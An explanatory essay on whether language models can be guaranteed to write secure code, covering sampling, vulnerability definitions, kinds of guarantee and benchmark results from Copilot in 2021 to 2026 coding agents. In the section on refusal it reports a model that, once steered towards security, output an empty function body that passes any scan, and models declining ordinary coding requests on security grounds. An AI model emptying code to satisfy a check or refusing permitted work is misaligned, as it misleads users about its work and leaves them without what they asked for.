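# Whether language models can be guaranteed never to generate insecure code

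## What a guarantee of secure code would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large amount of text, much of it source code, and it can then write new code in answer to a request in plain English. Programmers use these models through coding assistants like GitHub Copilot and general chat products such as Claude and Gemini. Some of the code the models produce works but is open to attack. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for four models whose weights anyone can download, 29.2% of the programs that worked failed the security test for the same task. Whether anyone could guarantee that a model will never produce insecure code depends on how models generate code and what makes code insecure.

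### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. In code, a token may be a keyword, an operator, or a name or part of one. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $N$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

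$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so a programmer who asks twice may get a safe function the first time and an unsafe one the second.

Most products do not sample from the model's full probability distribution. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes how common methods discard the unlikely tokens at each step and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. This makes some outputs impossible, but it does not guarantee secure code, because insecure patterns that are common in the training data are not unlikely. Always choosing the most likely token removes only the randomness, so the model gives the same answer to a given prompt every time, and that answer may be insecure.

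Pretraining, the long first stage of training, sets these probabilities by adjusting the model to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. That objective does not include security. *GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces insecure defaults to this stage, because large collections of code contain a lot of careless work.

Alignment tuning comes afterwards and shifts the model towards outputs that people prefer, either in general conduct or in secure coding specifically. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use coding as an example of why it is needed: an assistant should have knowledge of common programming mistakes, so that it can correct them, and should still write like the better programmers in its data. In the standard set-up, each output earns a reward $r(x,y)$, and the tuned model pays a penalty, of strength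 $\beta$, for drifting away from the model as it was before. In the best possible solution to that problem, the odds between any two outputs $a$ and $b$ follow a simple rule:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{P_{\text{new}}(b \mid x)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(b \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on the gap in reward, so tuning of this kind reweights the old distribution. Suppose that the untuned model writes a safe version of some function 60% of the time and an unsafe version 40% of the time, and that the reward puts the safe version ahead by $5\beta$. The odds then move by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and the unsafe share falls from 40% to roughly 0.45%. That is a big improvement, but it isn't zero, and no finite reward would make it zero. (Real training only approximates this optimum, so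 the formula describes the target and not any particular model.)

Yang and colleagues measured how much tuning reduces a model's "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than untuned ones, and at the start of an answer it could drop from 12 to 1.2. The tasks were mostly reasoning and prose. This narrowing can help or harm security, because a model with fewer plausible continuations is more consistent in producing both secure and insecure coding patterns.

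### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and a welcome message

The standard vocabulary comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An exploit is the input or series of steps used to take advantage of a vulnerability. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* page explains that CWE numbers identify types of weakness, while a specific vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE number once it is public.

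MITRE discourages the word "insecure" in the names of its entries, because the word gives no hint of the actual error. It is still the word everyone uses, and it is harmless with a fixed meaning: insecure code is code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit in the setting where the code runs. The last few words of that definition do a lot of work, as a very short program can show. This one, in the web language PHP, is adapted from MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for cross-site scripting:

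```php
function welcome($name) {
    return '<div class="header"> Welcome, ' . $name . '</div>';
}
```

The function puts a name into a web page unchanged. If the only caller passes the constant "Guest", nothing can go wrong. If the caller takes the name from the page's address, an attacker can put a script there instead and send the link to a victim, whose browser will run the script as though the site had written it. MITRE gives a worse example, in which the "name" is a fake login box that sends the victim's password to the attacker. If the name comes from the site's own database, the function is safe unless users typed in those names when they signed up.

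The three callers use the same two lines of logic. A reader who sees only the function cannot tell whether it is a vulnerability.

A good programmer would escape the name in this function anyway, replacing characters such as "<" with codes that the browser displays as text. This takes almost no effort, but the right way to escape text depends on where it will appear. MITRE warns that the usual HTML encoding is appropriate only in the body of a page, and that text inside a script, a style sheet or a web address needs other treatment. Cruder defences can damage the program. For example, a chat site that strips every "<" will lose its users' "<3" hearts. Defensive habits reduce the number of settings in which code is dangerous, often by a lot, but some remain.

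Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how common this dependence on outside facts is. They drew 300 functions at random from three popular datasets of vulnerable code, and two security researchers studied each function together with the patch that had changed it. The researchers judged 151 to be the source of a real vulnerability, but the function's own text was not enough to establish this for any of them. The missing fact was usually the behaviour of some other function (43–52% of cases, depending on the dataset) or the values that callers could pass in (40–47%). For instance, a function from a machine-learning library crashes if it is called to split its input into zero parts, and finding out whether that ever happens requires examining the callers.

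The result for all 151 probably slightly overstates how often context is needed. The flaws in the sample were often memory errors, and a function with an administrator's password written into it would need much less context to judge. Researchers in static analysis, the inspection of code without running it, already separate "manifest" bugs, which a tool can report without assumptions about the caller, from "latent" bugs, which need such assumptions. Still, newer work also shows flaws that depend on context. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes a function in PJSIP, a communications library, that reads past the end of a buffer. The evidence that this can happen is in a type definition and a caller. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports each finding with the context that would make it a real flaw, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict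 on single functions.

In safety engineering, a controller is any person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within limits. Its process model is the internal picture of that process that it uses to choose its actions. By these definitions, a language model that writes the welcome function with no information about the callers is a controller with a gap in its process model.

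### Three things "guaranteed" can mean

Four things can vary in a claim that a model's code is secure: the prompt $x$, the sample $y$ that the model produces, the deployment $d$, and the list $F$ of flaws that count. The deployment consists of the callers, the data sources, the server settings, and who can reach the system. The notation $\text{insecure}(y,d,F)$ means that code $y$, running in deployment $d$, has a flaw on list $F$ that an attacker could exploit.

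An *unconditional guarantee* covers all of it:

$$\forall x\;\; \forall y \text{ with } P(y \mid x) > 0\;\; \forall d:\;\; \text{not insecure}(y,d,F)$$

The guarantee would mean that the model's code has no exploitable flaw, for any prompt, any random sample and any deployment. In the strongest reading, the set of flaws $F$ contains every flaw, including types that nobody has catalogued yet. A single counterexample refutes the guarantee. The unescaped welcome function is one if any prompt gives it a positive probability, because in some deployment an attacker supplies the name.

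Requiring code to be secure in every deployment that fits the prompt may seem more reasonable than requiring it to be secure in every possible deployment. This requirement is weaker, but only slightly so for short prompts. For example, "write a function that welcomes a user by name" fits all three callers. Testing cannot establish either guarantee because tests cover only a sample of cases, so the argument for or against each has to be mathematical.

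A *conditional guarantee* concerns only code that has passed some check, and only deployments that meet stated assumptions $A$:

$$\forall x\;\; \forall y\;\; \forall d:\;\; \text{accepted}(y) \text{ and } A(d) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(y,d)$$

Here $\varphi$ is a precisely stated property that replaces the open-ended list of flaws. For the welcome function, $\varphi$ could be that the browser treats every character of the name as text. The assumptions could be that the output lands in the body of an HTML page, that the server declares its character encoding (otherwise browsers guess, and attackers can exploit a wrong guess), and that the escaping routine works as documented. The claim still covers all prompts and all samples, because the check applies to the code itself. It doesn't cover anything outside $\varphi$. For example, the guarantee would still hold if an accepted welcome function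 greeted one visitor with another visitor's name.

A *statistical guarantee* gives up "never" and bounds a rate. For a stated distribution $Q$ of requests, each with its deployment,

$$\Pr_{(x,d) \sim Q,\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{insecure}(y,d,F)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{at confidence } 1-\delta$$

Suppose testers draw 1,000 requests independently from $Q$, take one sample for each, and find no flaws. If the true rate were 0.3%, they would have about a 5% chance of finding none, so they can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%. A service that generates a million functions a day could stay within that bound and still produce nearly 3,000 insecure ones. The bound no longer applies if the requests stop resembling $Q$, as they will when an attacker chooses them, or if the developer changes the model.

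The list $F$ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because in practice it tends to shrink to the flaws that the testers' tools can find. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran three static analysers on the same programs from one model. CodeQL, which most earlier studies relied on, passed 99% of them, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. A manual check of a small sample of another model's programs found 21 that were vulnerable, of which CodeQL had caught 2. A statistical bound based on CodeQL alone would therefore have limited how often CodeQL flags a program, not how often the model writes a vulnerable one.

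Some papers on security methods state their scope. Thang and colleagues, who retrain a small set of a model's neurons to make its code safer, address ordinary prompts from developers who do not mention security. They exclude adversarial prompts, requests for deliberately malicious code, and flaws that only an analysis of several files or of the deployment would reveal. They promise a better baseline, not a guarantee, and any guarantee based on their result would have to include all those exclusions.

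### The model that always refuses

A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" meets the unconditional guarantee. It never produces code, so it never produces insecure code, whatever the prompt, sample, deployment or list of flaws. The other two guarantees are just as easy to satisfy, because a checker that rejects every program never accepts a bad one, and the refusing model's rate of insecure code is zero.

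Real models do sometimes refuse to write code. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which tested C and C++ code from models that are now old, records seven requests that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined on explicit security grounds. Llama 2 also refused often. Refusal was not a reliable sign of caution. For one request, the assistant with ordinary instructions declined, while the one told to write secure code produced vulnerable code.

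It is harder to notice when a model deletes functionality than when it refuses a task. Dai and colleagues asked a model for a function that creates a set of files, and got one that worked but let an attacker reach directories outside the intended one. They then applied a technique meant to steer the model towards secure code. The new version contained only the import lines and the function's name, with no body, so it would pass any security scan. Such output cannot inflate the secure-and-correct rate, which is the share of tasks whose solution both works and lacks the tested flaws. This rate can be much lower than a security score alone. On a set of 1,140 Python tasks, CodeQL found no flaws in 99% of GPT-4o's programs, but only 38% passed all their unit tests and had no flaws flagged by any of the three analysers used.

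Favouring function over security is at least as common as the reverse. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that benchmarks for coding models often reward working code and ignore security, which may lead developers to put function first in training.

A guarantee of secure code is worth having only if the code is also useful, so usefulness needs its own definition. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) counts refusals and invalid output as unsafe, so a model cannot improve its score by avoiding hard tasks. This rule does not test whether the code does what the programmer wanted. In one example from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, a model with security notes added to its prompt blocked the characters that an attacker would inject into a web header, but it also limited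 the header to a single language when the format allows several.

Some requests have no secure answer. If a programmer asks for a public page that runs any command a visitor types, the model should refuse, and a sensible guarantee should not count the refusal as a failure. A useful guarantee would be that the model delivers a working program without exploitable flaws for every request that has a secure solution. Deciding which requests have one requires a security policy, which defines what the system should allow and to whom. MITRE notes that such policies are generally implicit, in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. A policy has to be written down before a guarantee can refer to it.

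## Copilot in 2021 and later tests on short coding tasks

A single exploitable program is enough to disprove an unconditional guarantee for the model that wrote it. Within weeks of GitHub Copilot's release in June 2021, researchers had strong evidence that it had written such programs. Most tests since then have therefore examined how often models write insecure code, which flaws they write, and whether newer models do better.

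### Copilot in 2021

In 2021, Copilot was a preview product that suggested code as a programmer typed. It ran on Codex, a family of OpenAI models made by training GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. OpenAI had checked Codex's output for only one type of security weakness, poor cryptographic settings. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large measurement of the security of Copilot's code.

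"Asleep at the Keyboard?" tested Copilot on weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous types. It left out seven that its set-up could not test and used three scenarios for each of the other 18. Each scenario was a small unfinished program in C or Python, with a gap where the obvious code might be unsafe. In one, a comment asks for a function that removes an email address from a mailing list. Putting the address into the text of the database command lets an attacker add commands of their own (SQL injection), while passing it separately does not. The starting code never contained the weakness, so any flaw came from Copilot.

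Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each scenario. The researchers discarded duplicates and programs that would not compile. They used the static analyser CodeQL to assess 40 of the 54 scenarios and assessed the other 14 by hand. They checked each program only for the one weakness its scenario was about, and they resolved doubtful cases in Copilot's favour. For example, a completion that built an unsafe database command but stopped before running it counted as safe. They did not check whether the code did what the comment asked.

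Of 1,084 valid programs, 477 (44%) contained the weakness being tested for, including 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs. In 24 of the 54 scenarios, Copilot's highest-ranked suggestion was vulnerable. Two smaller experiments tested rewordings of a single database prompt and hardware designs in the language Verilog, and 37% and 28% of the resulting programs were vulnerable, respectively. Across all three experiments, which covered 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs, about 40% of programs were vulnerable, and this became the figure usually cited.

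Rates for individual types of weakness varied widely around the average. In the cross-site scripting scenarios, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 60% for path traversal, where an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the intended directory. In the C scenarios that involved requesting memory, Copilot rarely checked whether the request had succeeded before using the result, and 88% of the programs were vulnerable.

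One of the scripting scenarios is almost the same as the welcome function from the previous section. The prompt asks for a "function which says hello to the user". Copilot's top suggestion passed the name to a page template, which might or might not escape it. Its third suggestion inserted the name directly into the page without escaping it, and its fourth escaped the name first.

Adding a second database function to the same file changed the results much more than the other edits Pearce and colleagues made to the database prompt. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the added function was secure, none of 18 were, and when it was insecure, 17 of 18 were. One would expect this from a model trained to continue text in the style of what came before, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) finds the same effect in current coding agents. Adding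 "in a secure manner" to the comment gave 10 vulnerable programs out of 25, but in samples this small the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance.

Two limits of the study got lost as people repeated the 40%. Pearce and colleagues counted programs that definitely showed a listed weakness, and deliberately set aside whether anyone could exploit it. Their figure therefore counts likely cases of insecure code. They also had no human programmers for comparison. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later experiment by Asare and colleagues, who gave Copilot situations in which human developers had once introduced a vulnerability in C or C++. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it produced the fix, though less consistently than a human would. (The humans had all failed, because that was how the situations were chosen, so the comparison flatters Copilot.)

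### A model checker in 2024 and a rerun in 2025

In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) described a CSET test that gave 67 requests for C programs to five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, and small versions of Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral. The requests came from a public set designed to draw out weaknesses on MITRE's list. The researchers checked the programs with a different kind of tool, the model checker ESBMC, which searches systematically through a program's possible runs for one that breaks a safety rule, such as reading past the end of an array.

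ESBMC found a violation in about 48% of the programs and verified about 30% as free of the errors it checks for. The rest did not compile, timed out or caused some other error. All five models produced buggy code for at least 40% of the requests, and GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. Many of the bugs were serious memory errors.

Ji and colleagues suggest reading their results as a "rough upper bound" on how much insecure code models write with minimal intervention. That is reasonable in that the requests were written to elicit insecure code, but ESBMC could have missed some of it. Its rules covered memory and arithmetic, so a program that passed an attacker's text to the operating system could still have counted as secure.

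In November 2025, Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues reused the 2021 scenarios in *From Model to Breach*. They kept the 17 Python scenarios that CodeQL could check, fixed coding errors in four, and generated 25 completions per scenario with each of 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Between 10% and 37% of the valid programs were vulnerable, depending on the model. They concluded that the security of such models had stayed "largely unchanged over the past three years".

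That conclusion is a bit too pessimistic given their own numbers. The tables in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* list 111 vulnerable programs out of 335 (33%) for the same 17 scenarios. All but one of the 15 newer models had a lower rate, and their average was about 24%. The comparison is rough, since the 2021 study discarded duplicate answers and nobody outside GitHub knew Copilot's sampling settings. Still, the results look more like slow, uneven progress than none.

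Security does not improve consistently from one version of a model to the next. Training to follow instructions cut the vulnerable share from 33% to 10% for Google's CodeGemma and from 32% to 12% for StarCoder-2, but raised it from 28% to 37% for the largest Code Llama. Alibaba's newer Qwen3-Coder, at 18%, did worse than the tuned version of its predecessor, at 12%. Vallez and colleagues point out that developers almost never report security scores for new models. They mention that the makers of CyberSecEval, a security benchmark, tried using it to improve the largest Code Llama. The instruction-tuned version of that model did worst of the 15 tested here.

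Vallez and colleagues also rewrote the 17 scenarios as ordinary English requests, worded each in several ways, and scored seven models on a scale that combines a flaw's severity with its frequency. SQL injection had nearly disappeared, whereas 58% of Copilot's programs in the SQL injection scenarios had been vulnerable in 2021. But one path traversal scenario still scored about 7 out of 10 for all seven models. The largest Code Llama had the highest share of vulnerable programs but the best overall severity score, because many of its flaws were milder.

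### Veracode's test, 2025 to 2026

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, has tested more than 100 models on the same 80 tasks since 2025. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes the tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and C#) and four flaws. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography, and log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's log. Each task is a function with part of its code replaced by a comment that describes what the missing code should do. The prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own scanner checks the result only for the flaw that the task targets, and the pass rate is the share of tasks in which the scanner doesn't find it.

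The average security pass rate barely changed in a year. It was 55% in both the first report, in July 2025, and Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). In July 2026 it was 56%, even though nearly all of the code compiled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in that edition, at 68%, and six of the 11 new models scored between 50% and 53%.

The October 2026 edition reports an average of 62%, which Veracode (2026) calls the first meaningful gain of the series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tie for first at 73%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72%, GPT-5.6-Sol at 70% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 69%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is last at 44%.

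The July average covers 11 models and the October average covers 18. Only Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max is in both, and it scored 50% each time, so the rise reflects better new models. The leading score has barely changed since autumn 2025. Veracode gives the previous record as 68%, but its own test recorded 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, and the best model of autumn 2026 beat GPT-5 Mini's score by less than one task. The five points between GPT-5.5 and the new leaders amount to about four tasks. If the tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

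The breakdown by language and flaw is more informative than the average:

| Pass rate | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| C# | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| JavaScript | 56.8% | 57.0% |
| Java | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Weak cryptography | 86.7% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82.5% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.4% | 13% |

Veracode suspects that models do badly in Java because public repositories are full of Java code that predates modern security practice. That is plausible, but the company has not tested it. Pass rates have also differed widely by type of flaw since the first edition of the series, in which models passed about 80% of the SQL injection tasks and 13.5% of the cross-site scripting ones, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*.

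The rows for languages and flaws appear to cover every model in the series, including old ones, because the four languages average 53% in October and the four flaws about 50%, not 62%. The newest models must be doing much better on the hard flaws than these rows show. Each flaw accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so a model that passed every cryptography and SQL task would still need to pass 46% of the remaining tasks to reach 73% overall.

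Veracode's explanation of the gap is that passing values separately from a SQL query is safer whatever the data, while preventing cross-site scripting and log injection depends on knowing where the data came from, which a model cannot determine from one function. In July, Veracode called this "an architectural limitation" that more training data would not solve. Three months later, cross-site scripting was the main source of the improvement, and Veracode described it as the easiest flaw to fix through pattern recognition, which contradicts the July claim. The simplest reading is that a model can learn to escape text by default without knowing who supplied it. The same habit may also prevent log injection, but the October figures don't show that yet.

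Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. It sells the same kind of scanner that it used to grade the test, and its October release argues that a mid-tier model plus Veracode's scanning beats a frontier model with no checking. It also chose the four flaws partly because its scanner is accurate on them. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and publishing the method helps, but it is a good reason to look for independent results.

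### Figures from other testers

The closest thing to an outside check is a May 2026 test by IOActive, a security consultancy and so not a disinterested party either. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) used 730 requests in 27 programming languages, worded as a developer might type them, with no mention of security. Automated detectors gave each program 2 points if it was secure, 1 if its defences were incomplete and 0 if it was vulnerable. The 27 models and tools averaged 58.9% of the possible points, close to Veracode's figure from a much narrower test. About 53% of the programs were fully secure and 32% fully vulnerable.

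The agreement offers limited reassurance because a score with half marks is not the same quantity as a pass rate, and some of Flood's rankings are odd. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, above GPT-5.4 at 59.5%. Either small models are unexpectedly good at security, or the detectors reward something else, such as code that attempts less. The security score does not measure whether the programs work, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The report also gives inconsistent figures for Python, with 43% of programs vulnerable in one passage and 34% in another. The figure for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, is about 15% in both.

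Flood ran 20 models at five temperatures, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Security scores changed by about three points at most, so reducing randomness does little for the average score. Asking for secure code raised the scores of Anthropic's models by 5 to 7 points and OpenAI's by about 1, but lowered the scores of four of five locally run models. The software around a model made a larger difference. GPT-5.4 scored 79% inside OpenAI's Codex app, nearly 20 points more than on its own, and 84% with a security add-on. Even with the add-on, 90 of 730 programs were vulnerable.

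*SoK* (2026), an academic survey of secure code generation that includes new experiments, supports the pattern by flaw type. It found that working programs from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini could still be exploited through familiar weaknesses, including path traversal, cross-site scripting and log injection.

### Does reasoning make the difference?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In Veracode's October 2025 round, OpenAI's reasoning models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 passed 72% and 70% of the tasks, far more than any other model. GPT-5-chat, which does not reason first, passed 52%. Veracode (2025) attributed the reasoning models' higher scores to "reasoning alignment", meaning that the model evaluates and filters its output in several steps before it produces code.

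A gap of 18 to 20 points is about 15 tasks, probably too many to be noise. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat are different models and may differ in more than reasoning. Veracode's technology chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa says in TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* that OpenAI may have tuned the reasoning models on high-quality secure code, or explicitly taught them to weigh security trade-offs. Either would raise the score even if the reasoning steps had no effect.

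Later results suggest that reasoning is only part of the explanation. Veracode reports that OpenAI's next two releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, did no better than the older GPT-4.1 despite claims of improved reasoning. In Flood's test, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored 55.7% and 54.4%, slightly below the 56.6% scored by GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Across Veracode's series, reasoning models average 56% and the others 51%, but that comparison mixes models from different developers and of different sizes and release dates.

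*Compared to What?* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by running the same models on the same tasks with reasoning on and off. The tasks involved infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. Turning on the vendor's extended thinking reduced the density of security flaws by 13%, while telling the model to think step by step had no clear effect. So reasoning probably helps, though 13% is much less than the GPT-5 gap, where the failure rate fell by more than a third, from 48% to 30%. The models also barely used extended thinking. Their median reasoning on simple tasks was 29 tokens, about a sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of long deliberation.

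*SecPI* (2026) found that models wrote more secure code when their written reasoning dealt with security more thoroughly. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that what a model reasons about matters more than whether it reasons.

### What a pass rate says about everyday code

Unlike most everyday code, every one of Veracode's tasks contains an opportunity to write a particular flaw. A function that sorts a list of dates, for example, will not have an SQL injection flaw, even if it is written carelessly. A 62% pass rate on these tasks therefore does not mean that 38% of all AI-generated code is insecure.

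For everyday code, the expected number of flaws per request is roughly

$$\sum_k q_k \, f_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of requests that offer an opening for flaw $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the model falls for it. The benchmark estimates $f_k$ for four flaws and sets each $q_k$ to a quarter. Suppose that in a real project 2% of requests put a user's text on a web page, 3% write it to a log, 2% query a database and 1% encrypt something. With the October failure rates for the four flaws, the sum is about 0.047, or roughly one flaw per 21 requests. Those shares are invented, and another project could have very different ones. A statistical guarantee based on these tests would have the same problem, because the testers chose the distribution of requests.

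The average also depends on which flaws are tested. Veracode's is near the middle because two of its flaws are easy for models to avoid and two are hard. With the same models, a test of only cryptography and SQL injection would give about 85%, and a test of only the other two about 15%. The average is therefore useful for tracking change over time on the same tasks, but its level means very little.

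These tests can also make code look more secure than it is. Pearce and colleagues noted that many of their programs had several weaknesses, but they counted only the one they were looking for. Veracode does not test whether the code works, so a model could pass by leaving out the dangerous operation, although a manual check of a small sample suggested that this was extremely rare. Because static analysers make mistakes, some newer tests run the code and attack it instead. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares generations of models using CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in which a program fails the security test only if it misbehaves when given a malicious input.

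Code from real projects gives more direct evidence. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) collected snippets that developers had put into public projects and checked them for every weakness its tools could find. According to the later figures from this work, cited by Ji and colleagues, 33% of the Python snippets and 25% of the JavaScript snippets had a weakness, out of 452 snippets in total. These rates are close to the benchmark numbers, which suggests that the benchmark scenarios did not differ greatly from what early Copilot users asked for. Like the 2021 study, this one counted weaknesses rather than working attacks.

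The kinds of flaw may have changed since then. The security company Theori had agents built on five OpenAI and Anthropic models write 28 complete applications, then attacked them with its own testing product. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026), the team expected SQL injection and cross-site scripting everywhere but found very little of either. Cross-site scripting has one of the worst pass rates in Veracode's table, yet it was rare when the model wrote the whole application and had access to the code that supplied its data. Of the 434 flaws that Theori confirmed, the largest group, 21%, let an attacker exhaust the server's resources or run up a huge bill, for instance by sending unlimited requests. Veracode's 80 tasks do not test for this, and it would be hard to test in a short coding task, because the right limit depends on how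 much traffic the service should handle, which is often not in the code.

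## Coding agents at work in real repositories

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them, run commands and see the results. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex all work this way. When an agent adds a feature to an existing project, it can look up the callers, data sources and settings that a short coding task leaves out, which can help it find out whether its code would be exploitable. It can also attack its own code before handing it over. But agents mostly fail to find out whether their code is exploitable, at least on features that human developers once implemented insecurely.

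### How SusVibes builds a task

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark for agents that add features to real open-source projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want in plain language and accepting the result with little review.) Each task starts from a vulnerability that developers introduced and later fixed.

One example is an internal function for checking passwords in Django, a popular web framework. If an account has no usable password, the obvious code returns "no" immediately. An attacker who times the responses can then work out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a fake check in these cases, so the response takes about as long as usual.

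The researchers collected more than 20,000 code changes that fixed vulnerabilities. They kept changes to Python projects in which the developers had also updated the tests. For each one, they went back to the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, with no mention of security. Because the request describes the vulnerable version, it doesn't reveal the fix. A third agent then compared the repaired code with the request line by line. If the repair did something the request didn't call for, the process restarted with a larger deletion.

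The functional tests are the ones the project had before the fix, and the security tests are the ones its developers added with the fix. A task enters the benchmark only if three versions of the project behave as follows:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired feature | Pass | Pass |

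People also checked every security test and rewrote those that a different but equally secure solution would have failed. The published benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution is 175 lines long.

SusVibes avoids two problems of earlier tests. Every task has a known secure solution, so no agent fails because the request was impossible, and an agent can't score by leaving the feature out. But the tasks cover only features for which human developers wrote a vulnerable version, so the human score on first attempts is zero by construction. Passing the security tests shows that the code lacks the flaw in question, but it may have others.

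### First results

According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, the best combination in the paper's first version, Claude Sonnet 4 running in the open-source agent program SWE-agent, solved 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. In the published version, 57% of the same combination's solutions worked and 11.8% were both correct and secure, so about four in five of its working solutions had the flaw.

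Zhao and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of four models and three agent programs. The share of tasks solved both correctly and securely ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all four models could solve, its solutions were secure less often, at 21% against 30% on average. That comparison covers few tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 in any agent program.

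The agents already had a general reminder to consider security. The researchers tried two stronger hints with Claude Sonnet 4. When they named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the number of solutions that were both secure and working rose from 22 to 28. When they instead had the agent pick the likely weaknesses from a list before it started, that number rose to 27, but working solutions overall fell from 106 to 93. The agent picked about seven types per task, although the average task had barely more than one, and it still often missed the right one. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been both secure and correct stopped working.

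### The same benchmark on 2026 models

In 2026 Ilya Kabanov, of the research company The Weather Report, reran SusVibes on four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, commissioned and paid for the study. Checkmarx's summary of the results, *Capability Without Security*, states that The Weather Report kept full control of the design, evaluation and conclusions.

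The four models produced working code for 83–95% of 200 tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation, but only 24–36% of solutions both worked and lacked the flaw. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs*, a longer account of the study, reports that 65–75% of working patches had the flaw.

These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 36% of a model's solutions were secure and working, and no more than 95% worked, then at most 62% of its working solutions had the flaw. The summary page instead gives 24–36% as the share of working solutions that were secure, which fits better and would mean that roughly 20–34% of all solutions were both secure and working. Under either interpretation, most working solutions had the flaw.

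Express Computer, an Indian trade publication, reported that the secure share "stayed flat". That is wrong for SusVibes, where none of the combinations in the original paper exceeded 13%. Checkmarx claims instead that AI output is in effect "getting unsafer", because the gap between the two rates grew from 38 to 63 points for Claude models. This gap is the share of all tasks for which the agent delivers a working patch with the flaw in it. It grew because far more patches now work, even though the flawed share of working patches fell from about 80% to between 65% and 75%. A working patch from a newer agent is therefore slightly less likely to contain the flaw, but a team that merges whatever passes its functional tests will merge more flawed patches.

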